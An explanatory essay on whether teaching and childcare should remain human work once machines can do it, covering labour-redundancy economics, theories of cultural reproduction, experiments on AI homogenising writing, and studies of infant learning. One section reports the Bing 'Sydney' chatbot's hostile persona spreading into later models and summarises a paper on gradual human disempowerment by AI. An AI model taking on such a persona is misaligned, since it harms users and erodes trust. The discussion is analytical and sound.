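# Should teaching and childcare stay human after automation, and what is work when no one needs it done?

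## The question, and what an economy without material need means

Automating teaching and childcare means giving machines the work that adults now do in schools, nurseries and homes, such as explaining, correcting, feeding, comforting and keeping watch. Most debate about it concerns whether machines can do this work well enough. Another debate is about whether people should keep doing the work even if machines can. The best-known argument for this concerns cultural reproduction, the passing of a group's language, knowledge, norms and sense of identity from one generation to the next. This debate is part of a larger one about what work is, and whether people need it, once machines can produce everything anyone requires and nobody has to earn a living.

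Suppose every household in a country receives enough to live on comfortably, whether or not anyone in it has a job. At one primary school there, each pupil has a machine tutor, and children who learn from the tutor do as well on every test the school uses as children who learn from its best teacher. The school could get the same test results without her, and she doesn't need the salary, but she would like to carry on and some parents want her to. The school board has to decide whether to keep her class open and whether to pay her for teaching it.

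### Will, should and worth

The board's decision combines three questions that need different kinds of answer. The first is whether people will still teach, which is a prediction about what teachers enjoy, what parents ask for and what governments fund. The second is whether they should, which is a matter of ethics and politics, and the answer could be yes even if few people would choose to. The third is what their teaching would be worth to the children and to the teachers themselves.

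An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another. A poll in which parents ask for human teachers is evidence about what will happen, but fairly weak evidence about what should happen. If teaching gives a teacher's life meaning, the class is valuable to her, but that doesn't give children a reason to attend.

The prediction is also separate from the question of pay. In the interview *Anton Korinek* (Sablik, 2025), the economist imagines that robots can do everything humans do for a penny a day. People who cared enough about the meaning they get from work would still work for that penny, which amounts to volunteering, and Korinek points out that many retirees already volunteer and are very happy doing it. So some people would probably go on teaching for next to nothing, though whether their pupils would benefit is a separate question.

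The outcome value of a task is the worth of what it achieves, such as a child being able to read. Its process value is the worth of doing it in a certain way or having a certain kind of agent do it, such as a child learning to read from her grandfather. In the imagined school, the machine matches the teacher on every outcome the school measures, so a case for keeping the teacher has to rest on process value or on outcomes the school doesn't measure.

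### How much of a teacher's job machines can do in 2026

The closest real equivalent of the imagined school is Alpha School, an American network of 46 private schools. Krudy and Miller report in *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?* that its pupils spend two hours a day on core subjects with AI tutoring, and that adults are still there to motivate them, though the company calls these adults "guides" and uses them in place of conventional teachers. Alpha promises that children learn twice as fast this way. According to internal data that Arshad (2026) reports in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day*, 42% of students met that goal in maths and reading, though a child can miss a target that high and still learn a good deal. Families who can pay $75,000 in tuition are not a typical sample, so the successes are weak evidence of what the software contributes. Randolph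 reports in *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* that researchers consider the science far from settled.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a broader estimate. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares what AI systems can do in nine cognitive, social and physical domains with what each occupation demands. The smaller the gap, the closer AI is to meeting the job's demands. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the results by occupational group. The gap is 0.8 for office and administrative support, and 5.8 for both educational instruction and legal work. Only community and social service work has a larger gap, at 6.4.

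The task of adapting lessons to pupils' differing needs shows why teaching scores so high. OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* places it at level 4 or 5, at or near the top of the scales, in language, problem solving and social interaction. The OECD calls these judgements tentative, and the indicators behind them date from 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, so 5.8 probably overstates the remaining distance, at least on the cognitive side.

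EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn't Optional in the Classroom* describes a study, led by Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University, in which seven middle-school maths teachers used ChatGPT to fit word problems to their pupils' interests. The teachers repeatedly had to fix the results. A problem about video games in general did not work, while one about a single game did. The study was small, and the teachers supplied knowledge of particular children that ChatGPT lacked. A system that had followed a child for years might also have that knowledge.

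Punya Mishra raises a deeper doubt in *What do teachers do that AI tutors cannot?* (2026), written for Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions. Mishra objects to treating teaching as the delivery of information, and gives the example of a science teacher in New Delhi who noticed a ten-year-old's interest in science and took the trouble to tell the child's mother. After that, the child could imagine becoming a scientist. A machine could detect the interest and send the message, but it is much less clear that this would have had the same effect.

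Machines can do parts of the job, some of them well, but nobody has yet shown a machine doing all of it. The occupation might survive even if a machine did most of the work. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that customers may want human contact, institutions may require an accountable person, and lower costs may raise demand enough for employment to grow.

### From one task to every task

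Teachers' future pay depends on how far automation goes in the whole economy. Machines "taking all the jobs" can mean several different conditions, which Korinek and Juelfs (2022) define precisely in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*. Let F(ℓ, m) be the output an economy produces from an amount of labour ℓ and a quantity of machines m, with machines counted in units that cost one dollar each to use, and let c₀ be the cost of keeping one worker alive.

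| Stage | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of a task | (none: some tasks still need people) | A machine can do one particular thing, such as marking a spelling test |
| Perfect substitutability | F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m) for some Δm | Enough extra machines could replace any amount of labour, at whatever cost |
| Strong redundancy | The same, with Δm < c₀ℓ | The extra machines cost less than the upkeep of the workers they replace |
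| Weak redundancy | F_ℓ(ℓ, m) < c₀ | One more worker adds less output than the worker's upkeep costs, so the market wage is below subsistence |

The cost of a machine limits the wage of any worker it can replace. A school that cares only about results won't pay a teacher more than an equally good machine costs. For two centuries, workers have avoided falling wage limits by moving to jobs that only people could do. If machines can do every job as well as people, no such jobs will remain, and if machines also keep getting cheaper, the limit can fall below the price of food and shelter.

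In a competitive economy, strongly redundant labour is also weakly redundant, but the reverse does not hold. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs one worker to press the machines' on-switch every morning. Labour is essential there, since nothing runs without that worker, yet the wage is below subsistence because nobody needs a second one. Weak redundancy also depends on how many people want jobs. A generous welfare system could draw enough people out of the labour market to raise the wage above subsistence without any change in technology. Weak redundancy is the form that matters for people's lives, because jobs could still exist but the market wage would be too low to live on.

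If replacing one unit of human labour in its most expensive use costs c_m, subsistence costs c₀, and the replacement cost halves every two years, reaching strong redundancy would take 2 × log₂(c_m / c₀) years. The halving assumption generalises Moore's law, the long-running pattern of improvement in computer chips. With a substitute at $1 billion and subsistence at $1,000, the substitute has to become a million times cheaper. A million is about 2²⁰, so this takes 20 halvings, or about 40 years.

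The wait in this example depends on the logarithm of the starting cost, so a machine that starts at $1 million would take only about 20 years. If the cost halved every four years, the original 40 years would become 80. The billion-dollar figure also describes the hardest job in the economy to replace, so the wait for a more ordinary occupation could be decades shorter. The weak point is the assumption of steady halving, which comes from computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on the observation that perception and movement, which people find effortless, often take far more computation than mathematics does. If physical tasks require enough computation, people may go on doing them for a very long time. Childcare involves a lot of lifting, wiping and catching, and for that reason alone may remain human work longer than classroom instruction.

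The same note starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In this model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that would replicate a person's work, while the labour share, the fraction of all income paid for human work, shrinks towards zero. If output grows fast enough, wages can stay well above subsistence and still be a negligible share of everything the economy produces, so a falling labour share does not necessarily mean that workers are redundant.

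Economists often reply that comparative advantage will protect people. A country that is worse at producing everything still gains from trade by specialising in what it is least bad at, and by the same logic humans should gain from trading with machines. Korinek and Juelfs answer that trade theory takes a country's workers as given and doesn't address whether they produce enough to cover the cost of supporting them. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some farm work after the tractor arrived, but farmers stopped keeping them because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. This answer seems right if buyers don't care who does the work, but Korinek and Juelfs accept that for some services buyers may care.

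### Why redundancy does not end material need

Machines productive enough to make labour redundant could produce an enormous amount, but people would not necessarily get any of it. Korinek and Juelfs model a person who needs c₀ to survive, could earn w by working all the time, and also receives T from elsewhere, such as dividends, rent or a public payment. If T and w together are less than c₀, the person dies. If together they are enough but T alone is not, the person has to work. Once T exceeds c₀, the person can choose whether to work.

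In an economy without material need, T is high enough that everyone has what they need whether or not they work. Needs here should include more than the bare survival that c₀ stands for. This definition does not depend on w. A rich country could meet it while human labour was still valuable, by taxing and sharing well, and people with large inheritances already live under these conditions privately. In the opposite case, human labour is redundant but its replacement's output is not shared, so people who own nothing starve even though output is at a record high.

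Korinek and Juelfs call it a fallacy that the economy would correct this by itself because firms need customers and customers need wages. Machines can produce inputs for other machines, for example when server farms replace agricultural ones, and people with income from capital or land can still buy things. Everyone else has to be given an income deliberately, perhaps through benefits or widely spread ownership. Korinek and Juelfs think this should in principle be easy with so much to distribute, and would then phase work out.

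The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson are less optimistic. About 60% of the value added in industrialised economies now goes to labour, and without a market for labour most people would have nothing to sell. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson doubt that the few who might own the machines would be generous merely because they could afford to be. They propose giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth, so that income would not depend on a new political decision each year. Abundance alone would not remove their worry, which is about politics. The school example assumes an economy without material need, which is a demanding assumption.

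Such an economy would still have scarcity. Autor and Thompson mention beachfront property in Monterey, exclusive experiences and social esteem. Human time would also be scarce, and it is the scarcity that matters most for teaching. Machine lessons can be copied without limit, but if forty families want their children to have the teacher in the example and she takes fifteen, more computing power won't make room for the rest.

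Autor and Thompson call the end of labour scarcity "intolerable abundance", a phrase they borrow from Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics. Simon coined it to mock the idea, in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May 1966. He was replying to Robert Heilbroner, who had worried that automation would bring long-run unemployment or a glut. Simon wrote that unemployment was under 4% after half a century of rapid technical progress, and that the problems of that generation and the next were problems of scarcity. He added that people could surely think up reasonable ways to spend an average income of $112,000 in 2046. He had a point about his own time, but he limited the claim to his generation and his children's, and 2046 is now twenty years away. He also assumed that people would have the $112,000.

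### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what would be left for people to do in a world that had solved its practical problems. He distinguishes two conditions. In one, shallow redundancy, machines do all paid work better and more cheaply than people, but a person can still garden, raise children, play music or study, and these efforts still accomplish something. Calum Chace notes in a review of the book that Bostrom allows for a few surviving jobs even here, where customers want a practitioner who is conscious or has moral status, though conscious machines would threaten those jobs too.

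Deep redundancy makes unpaid effort useless as well. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book gives two of Bostrom's examples. Exercise would serve no purpose if tiny robots conditioned the body during sleep, and neither would study if brain editing installed knowledge directly. Bostrom also includes parenting. By Chace's account, he thinks that robots could be better parents than humans and that raising children could not fill enough of a very long life to give it its purpose.

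Hammerton expects many readers to consider these questions a low priority because they depend on such remote technology. That is a fair reaction for exercise and study, but the questions arise sooner for teaching, which requires only a good enough automated tutor. A father who teaches his daughter to read is unpaid, so the loss of teachers' wages does not affect him. Yet if a machine would have taught her better, his effort adds nothing to how well she reads, and anyone who thinks he should continue needs some other reason.

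## What teaching and childcare pass on, and who decides it when machines teach

A father who teaches his daughter to read also passes on his accent, the stories his own mother read to him and his habit of arguing aloud with the author. All of this is cultural reproduction, and much of it is unplanned. Social reproduction is broader and includes all the work of bearing, feeding, raising and caring for people. A machine that changes a baby's nappy at night does social reproduction but almost no cultural reproduction.

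Most childcare keeps children alive and teaches them a way of life at the same time. A meal, for example, also teaches a child what her people count as food, who eats first and whether children may talk. A family that hands the feeding to a machine therefore hands over some of the teaching too, even if it never meant to. Sociologists of education often use "social reproduction" to mean the handing down of class positions from parents to children, but "class reproduction" is a clearer name for that.

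### Six things a teacher delivers

A teacher supplies at least six things, some much easier to replace than others. In the table, "machine tutor" means software that talks, listens and adapts to the pupil but has no body.

| What the teacher delivers | A book | A recording | A machine tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, to anyone who can read | Yes | Yes, and it answers questions |
| Skills | Partly: it gives instructions but cannot correct | Partly: it shows how an expert does it | Yes for speech and screen work, less so for physical skills |
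| Norms and values | It can state and illustrate them | It can show people acting on them | It can also insist on them in its dealings with the child |
| Belonging and identity | Raw material only | Raw material, with voices and faces | It can encourage the child, but the group has to accept her |
| Sorting and credentials | No | No | It can examine, but an institution has to honour the result |
| Custody of children | No | No | Not without a body and someone answerable |

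Unlike a book, a machine tutor can enforce norms by refusing a copied answer or making two children take turns. It is less clear that it can set an example. A teacher who admits to her class that she marked a test wrongly shows them that owning up is uncomfortable and that adults do it anyway. Software can produce the same words, but the children may reasonably doubt that saying them was hard.

The Argentine education scholar Mariano Narodowski (2025), in *Teaching without Teachers*, argues that computers could eventually do everything on such a list. He starts from the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can specify exactly. Teaching follows patterns that researchers can observe, such as explaining, checking and adjusting to the learner, so he concludes that computers could do it without understanding anything. But the Church–Turing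 thesis doesn't show that teaching is a procedure of this kind. Narodowski replies that only the effects matter. This is reasonable, but it makes his claim a prediction about what machines will achieve with children, which only trials can test.

He also warns against confusing what is meaningful with what is indispensable. The warning is fair for explaining and even for encouragement. It is harder to apply to belonging, because a child belongs to a group when its members count her as one of them. A machine can teach her the group's history and jokes, but the members still have to accept her. Credentials also depend on other people. Software may mark an exam as well as any examiner, but the certificate has value only because universities and employers honour it.

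Narodowski thinks custody explains much of why schools survive in their present form. Mass schooling allowed adults to work away from their children, and someone still has to watch the children while their parents work. If parents no longer had to earn a living, this reason for school would weaken, even if machines couldn't look after children. Parents might still want time to themselves, and children might still want each other's company.

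### Why groups teach their young

The American philosopher John Dewey begins *Democracy and Education* (1916) with the fact that people die. All the adults who carry a group's knowledge and customs will die within some decades, and newborns arrive with neither. If the old didn't teach the young, ordinary death would end the group as surely as a plague that killed everyone at once.

Dewey adds that if people lived forever they might still teach newcomers, but from personal interest and not because society needed it. A machine that stores everything a group knows and can teach it on request puts the group in roughly that position, because if one generation neglected its teaching, the next could still recover the knowledge. So if the case for human teaching rests only on the danger of losing what the group knows, good enough machines remove that case.

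But Dewey also gave teaching a role that machines can't fill so easily. He thought society exists in transmission as well as by means of it. People form a community when they share aims and beliefs, and they come to share them by communicating, which changes both speaker and listener. Someone who explains an experience to another person has to look at it as the listener would, and ends up seeing it differently. If machines did all the explaining, children might learn everything the adults knew, but the adults would lose their main occasion for working out what they think.

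This doesn't make every human teacher valuable. Dewey says that a parent or teacher who merely gives orders has a machine-like relation with the child, and that a letter can join people thousands of miles apart more closely than some who share a house. He also calls schools a "relatively superficial" means of transmission, compared with ordinary life among adults. If he is right, a town could automate its lessons and lose little of its culture, as long as its kitchens, playgrounds and workshops stayed full of people, but automating its nurseries would be a bigger change.

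In *Education and Sociology* (1922), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim defines education as the influence that adult generations exert on those not yet ready for social life, and calls it a methodical socialisation of the young. It gives all children the ideas and habits that their society requires of everyone, and gives each child those that a particular class or occupation requires, because a society needs both sameness and variety. The definition excludes machines, which don't belong to an adult generation, but this is weak evidence that they can't educate, because Durkheim based it on what all past systems had in common, and all of them had human teachers. He also credits books, monuments and tools with carrying culture across generations. In his terms, it is more useful to ask which adults' influence the machine carries.

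Durkheim trusted the state to answer that question. He thought it could teach a core of principles that nearly everyone already accepted, such as respect for reason, science and democratic morality. His successors Pierre Bourdieu and Jean-Claude Passeron are far more suspicious. In *Reproduction in Education, Society and Culture* (first published in French in 1970), they argue that schools pass on an essentially arbitrary culture, which owes its standing to the power of the groups behind it but appears to owe it to merit. Children whose families already speak and read as the school does find lessons easy, and the school mistakes that ease for talent. The qualifications these children earn then help pass privilege from parents to children.

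*Educación y reproducción social*, which traces the theme from Durkheim to Bourdieu, credits Bourdieu with challenging the belief that schooling overcomes inequality. Reay (2022), in *The more things change the more they stay the same*, defends the continuing relevance of Bourdieu and Passeron's *Reproduction* but notes that critics found it deterministic. The critics have a point, since many children do better at school than the theory predicts. Machines could reduce inequality or reinforce it. A free tutor would give poor children something only rich families used to be able to afford, but it would also have its own culture, and children who already shared that culture might benefit most.

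Cultural-evolution theory, which studies how ideas and customs spread and change, distinguishes vertical transmission from parents to their children, oblique transmission from other adults, and horizontal transmission between people of the same age. A parent's odd way of telling a story reaches two or three children, so a population that learns mostly from parents keeps many versions of it. A schoolteacher's version reaches about thirty children a year. A machine tutor is like an unrelated adult who teaches millions of children at once, and if most children learned mainly from the same one, its version could displace the others within a generation. Playmates would limit this to some degree, because children also learn much of their speech and manners from one another.

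### A foreign nanny, a set of recordings and a dead language

Suppose a couple in Stockholm hire a nanny from Manila to look after their son until he starts school. She is human and affectionate, but the culture she passes on isn't theirs. The boy learns her lullabies and some Tagalog, and he still grows up Swedish because his parents, playmates and neighbours are. Human care is therefore not enough to pass on a particular culture, and a carer from outside the group doesn't stop everyone else from passing it on. Parents who object to a machine nanny on cultural grounds need to explain why they would accept her.

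Suppose that someone learns a language entirely from recordings of its last speakers, and learns it well. She has the words, grammar and accent, but no speaker ever answered her or learned anything from her. Reproduction has succeeded if we measure it by content, but by Dewey's measure it is only half done, because she has the group's language without any common life. If a second person learns from the same recordings and the two start talking, they begin to form a common life.

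Cornish, the Celtic language of Cornwall in south-west England, went through something like this with books. It had died out as a community's everyday speech by about 1800. In the twentieth century enthusiasts rebuilt it from old manuscripts, and a few of them raised children in it. The revivers had to guess at some of the pronunciation and invent words for modern things. A purist could say this makes it a new language, though languages with an unbroken line of speakers change too. The manuscripts preserved the material, and it became a culture again when living people decided it was theirs and used it with each other.

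In all three cases, the content can reach people without a member of the group passing it on in person, but living people still have to take it up. A machine could therefore carry out one step of the process, perhaps many, as long as a human group receives the content at the end. Somebody would still have to decide what the machine passed on.

### What happens when culture no longer needs people to carry it

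*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives the most developed account of how a culture run by machines could go wrong without anyone intending it. The paper treats ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread. Until now they could spread only through people, which kept them roughly in line with human interests. Useful practices, such as recipes or ways of settling quarrels, spread well because they helped the people who adopted them. Very harmful ones spread less because communities that adopted them tended to fail in competition with others.

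Kulveit and colleagues think AI could loosen this connection because it is the first technology that might replace human thinking at every stage of culture, including making things, passing them on and choosing between them. Earlier media, such as the printing press, still needed people to write and read. Once AI systems do much of the selecting, cultural variants may spread because they are easy for machines to process and transmit. They build on Brinkmann and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that AI tools were already shaping what people create by suggesting phrases and steering taste.

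Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' systems then took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduced it so easily.

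The paper predicts that people will adopt such systems willingly, because machines can offer more patience, affection, mentoring and educational support than any human workforce could. Teaching gives a culture its next generation of hosts, so machine teaching looks like an important step toward a culture that doesn't need humans. But a culture that machines teach to children still needs human hosts, and a practice that children find useless or unbearable will have trouble lasting. Machine teaching does remove a second filter, the adults who quietly drop the parts of a syllabus they think are foolish.

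Abundance would weaken the other safeguard, material need, whether people or machines did the teaching. A community whose customs left it unable to feed itself used to shrink or change. Without that pressure it would carry on in comfort, which would allow both harmless eccentric communities and cults to last.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that such scenarios take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. The worry about teaching would apply even with AI tutors only moderately better than today's, if most children used them and a handful of companies made them.

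### Experiments on whether AI makes people write alike

The best direct test of whether one AI system makes different cultures more alike is *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had lived in their country all their lives. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 participants chosen at random saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore.

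The researchers turned each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then used these to measure how similar pairs of essays on the same topic were. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Essays also grew more alike within each country, but by less. Giving AI only to the Indians moved their writing towards unaided American writing by more than giving it only to the Americans moved theirs towards unaided Indian writing.

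A simple classifier trained to guess the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time on essays written without AI help and 83.5% of the time on essays written with it. On the emails alone, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. That is only slightly better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian", since 36 of the 65 assisted writers were Indian. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the drop, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

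AI suggestions changed how Indians described their festivals more than which festivals they chose. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival, yet 5 of 36 Indians with AI wrote about Christmas, about the same share as the 3 of 24 without it. An unaided writer on Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and rituals for cows, while an assisted one wrote about lights, sweets, family gatherings and happiness. Indians also accepted more suggestions than Americans did and gained less speed from each one. This is a small example of the pattern Bourdieu and Passeron saw in schools, which best serve the people whose culture they already share.

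The similarity comparison uses 6,960 pairs of essays written by only 118 people, so the pairs aren't independent and the tiny p-values overstate the certainty. This problem affects the classifier's result less, and its p-value was a more modest 0.03. The experiment also didn't test how participants wrote the next day without the tool, so it doesn't show whether the suggestions changed their writing beyond the task, which matters most for cultural reproduction.

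A later trial found changes in what people argued as well. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked alone, and 55 could use a language model however they liked. About half of the 55 let the model write much of the text. Their essays were more alike, and took a neutral position 68.9% more often than those of the people who worked alone. These heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them. The rest of the 55, who only consulted the model or refused to use it, wrote essays as varied as those of the people who worked alone.

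Participants chose how much to rely on the model, so people without strong opinions may have relied on it more. The same team avoided that problem in a second test, in which they asked models from three companies to revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Human revisions had been small and had gone in many directions, but all three models moved the essays a long way in the same direction. The models often altered the argument even when asked only to fix the grammar. If that holds for AI tutors, competition between companies would not restore much variety.

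Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker than it first appeared. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined a finding by Liu that conservatives' comments on Reddit had grown more alike after ChatGPT's release. They found that the similarity score mostly reflected comment length. When they replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of the effect remained. A similar jump on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange disappeared once they allowed for length. But an earlier experiment, in which people who saw one AI-generated idea wrote more similar stories, held up under all three scoring models they tried. The Indian and American essays should also be fairly safe from this problem, since participants were assigned at random and the four groups wrote at similar length.

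Wording seems to converge more readily than ideas do. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code that people submitted to contests on the data-science site Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026. The text of the code became more alike, including a shared preference for the number 42, but Burtch found no convergence in how people approached the problems. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) describes a study of 880,000 texts in which AI similarly made the style more uniform but did not change the core content.

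Style matters to culture in its own right because an accent or a turn of phrase shows others where someone comes from. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals* (2026) found that running research abstracts through a language model weakens the traces of the writer's native language. The paper describes this effect as an upper bound, since real researchers don't rewrite everything with one model.

### Who loses most when everyone shares one tutor

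A mathematical model by Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, shows how such small pushes could add up. Each writer i has a preferred style rᵢ, which is a set of frequencies for words and constructions, and everyone uses an AI whose style is q. At each step the writer moves part of the way towards a blend of the two, and in the long run settles at

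(1 − λ)rᵢ + λq

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the pressure to conform. If λ is 1, everybody ends up writing like the machine. If it is lower, some of the differences survive.

Next, suppose the company keeps retraining the AI on what its users write. If λ is the same for everyone, the AI's style settles at the average of all the users' preferred styles, weighted by how much each user counts in training. For example, if a majority style has 95% of the weight and a minority style has 5%, the AI's style becomes 95% majority and 5% minority. With the same λ of 0.8 for both groups, majority writers keep 96% of their original style, while minority writers keep only 24% of theirs.

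Thejaswi and colleagues also show that personalised AIs, each retrained partly on its own user's writing, can keep people different indefinitely. If writers choose how far to conform, they may conform more than is good for everyone, because each one ignores how their distinctiveness benefits other people. All of these results come from theory and simulation.

The model fits children badly, which makes the worry more serious. In the model, variety survives because each writer has a preferred style, rᵢ, and never gives it up. Adults already have such a style when they start using the machine, but a child who learns to talk and write from the machine gets her preferred style partly from it. The source of variety would have to be elsewhere in her life, such as her parents, her friends or a human teacher.

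### Human schools as a comparison

Schools staffed by people have also weakened local cultures, often deliberately. In nineteenth-century Wales, some teachers hung a wooden token, the Welsh Not, on any pupil they heard speaking Welsh. Boarding schools for Native American children in the United States forbade them to speak their own languages. Narodowski, drawing on the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, describes mass schooling as a technology that states used to produce social cohesion from the centre. Durkheim wanted only state-certified teachers in any school, public or private, and feared that without the state, education would break up into "an incoherent babble". Anyone who defends human teachers because they protect cultures from a central power has to account for this history.

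Human schools differed from one country to the next, and they depended on the cooperation of many thousands of teachers. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point about governments, whose officials and soldiers can question or refuse an order. A teacher who thought the language rule was cruel could stop listening for violations in the playground, whereas a machine tutor would apply the rule in every classroom at once. But inspectors could read a machine's instructions and replay its lessons, while nobody knows everything a teacher says behind a closed door. Central control would therefore be stronger with machines, but it could also be easier to expose if the law gave outsiders a right to inspect them.

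Machines could also rescue cultures that human schools can no longer serve. Forty elderly speakers of a language can't staff a school, but a tutor built from their recordings could let every child in the community practise it. The recordings would be limited, and once the last speakers had died, nobody could tell the machine's mistakes from correct usage. That would still be better than losing the language, and the people who revived Cornish had less to work with. It is less clear whether the language would matter outside lessons. *Gradual Disempowerment* observes that many Indigenous cultures in North America use modern tools to produce more elaborate art and spread their knowledge more widely than before, yet remain marginal within modern states.

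A tutor's defaults can be changed. Before running their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues noticed that the model suggested Western things by default but switched to Indian ones when the text already had an Indian context. Somebody has to supply that context, and it could be the tutor's makers, a ministry, a parents' association, a church or each family separately.

These choices can fail in opposite directions. Cultural reproduction needs people in a group to have much in common with each other and to differ from other groups. One tutor for the whole world would wear away the differences between groups. A tutor perfectly fitted to each child would preserve differences, but the children on one street might have no songs, stories or heroes in common. Dewey offers a way to judge the arrangements in between in a later chapter of *Democracy and Education*, online at Teaching American History.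 He asks how many interests a group's members consciously share, how varied those interests are, and how freely the group deals with others. A gang of thieves does badly on both shared interests and outside contact, because its members share little except plunder and have to keep to themselves.

A sect whose machine tutor taught only its doctrine might pass on its culture flawlessly and still fail Dewey's test. A village that used a tutor to teach children their grandparents' language alongside the national one would do well on it. The school board in the imagined country would need to know who can change its tutor's defaults and whether parents would find out about any changes.

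## What children learn from people and from machines

If only effects matter, as Narodowski holds, the choice between human and machine teachers is partly a question for experiments. Psychologists were running such experiments on babies long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The results depend a good deal on the child's age and on whether the machine replaced an adult or worked under one.

### Babies and a foreign language

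Babies are born able to hear the differences between speech sounds in every language. Between about six and twelve months, they become much worse at hearing differences that the language around them doesn't use. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether contact with a foreign language would reverse this decline, and whether the contact had to be with a live person. They randomly assigned 32 nine-month-old American babies to hear either Mandarin or English. Each baby had twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, in which native speakers sat about a metre away, read picture books, played with toys and used the baby's name.

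Afterwards the researchers played each baby a Mandarin consonant repeatedly. If the baby turned its head when the sound changed to a similar one, a mechanical bear banged a drum. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The ten babies who heard Mandarin and completed the study averaged 65.7%, against 56.7% for the eleven who heard English. After only five hours of Mandarin, the first group's scores were not detectably different from those of babies raised in Taiwan.

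In a second experiment, one new group of babies watched a DVD of the same speakers with the same books and toys, and another heard only the sound. The 28 babies who finished heard about 50,000 Mandarin syllables, compared with about 33,000 for the live group, but did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

This is good evidence that babies of that age learn little from a recording, but weaker evidence that they need a human being. The groups were tiny, and a third of the babies in the first experiment dropped out. Kuhl and colleagues also ran the live and recorded versions separately, so babies were not randomly assigned to a person or a recording. A DVD differs from a person in two ways, since it is not physically there and can't respond. The babies paid less attention to the video, which averaged 2.79 out of 5 for attention, compared with 3.53 for the live speaker. Attention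 can't be the whole explanation, though, because babies who saw the video attended far more than those who only heard the audio, but learned no more.

Later work from the same research group makes the findings less clear-cut. In Conboy (2015), babies learned Spanish sounds from live tutors on the same schedule of twelve sessions, but this time researchers measured learning with brain recordings. In another study, babies started foreign-language videos themselves by touching a screen, either alone or beside another baby. The study included 31 infants, according to The Doctor Will See You Now. The babies with a partner showed a more mature brain response to the new sounds, according to UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018).

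The partner knew no more of the language than the babies did, so the benefit came from company rather than instruction. Kuhl thinks babies learn more with a social partner because the partner makes them more alert. If that is right, a second baby at the same machine could provide some of the benefit of a live teacher.

### Toddlers, talking robots and AI toys

Video chat helps to separate responsiveness from physical presence, both of which a DVD lacks, because the person on the screen can respond but is somewhere else. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes an experiment in which Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff taught children aged 24 to 30 months four invented verbs, such as "meeping" for turning a toy in a particular way. They taught some children in person, some over video chat, and some with a recording of the experimenter chatting with a different child. The toddlers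 learned the verbs in person and over video chat but not from the recording, which suggests that responsiveness matters more than a body in the room.

*Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) found a less encouraging result in a larger sample of 176 toddlers, aged 24 and 30 months. A speaker, either live or on video and either responsive or not, taught them a new word. Responsiveness on a screen was not enough for the toddlers to learn it. Nobody has fully reconciled the two findings. Both concern a person on a screen, so a machine tutor for two-year-olds would have to teach in a setting where even people sometimes fail.

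By age three or four the gap has mostly closed, at least for vocabulary and stories. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* (2020) compared a reader in the room, a reader on video chat, and a recorded reader who pauses as if listening to the child's answers, and the children gained equally from all three. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development* (2024), a review of research on children aged 3 to 11, lists many experiments in which children learned words from video. Other parts of language may be harder to learn this way. Kuhl and colleagues cite earlier work in which preschoolers learned vocabulary from television but not grammar or speech sounds.

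In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning* (2019), 17 children aged four to six played a storytelling game with a robot eight times over two months. The robot behaved like a slightly older playmate. Over time, the children used more of its phrases in their own stories, and those who copied it most scored highest on a vocabulary test. The children did not play the game with a human friend, so the study can't show whether they would have copied a friend more than the robot. But it is direct evidence that young children pick up a machine's way of talking, for which the experiments on adult writers gave only indirect support.

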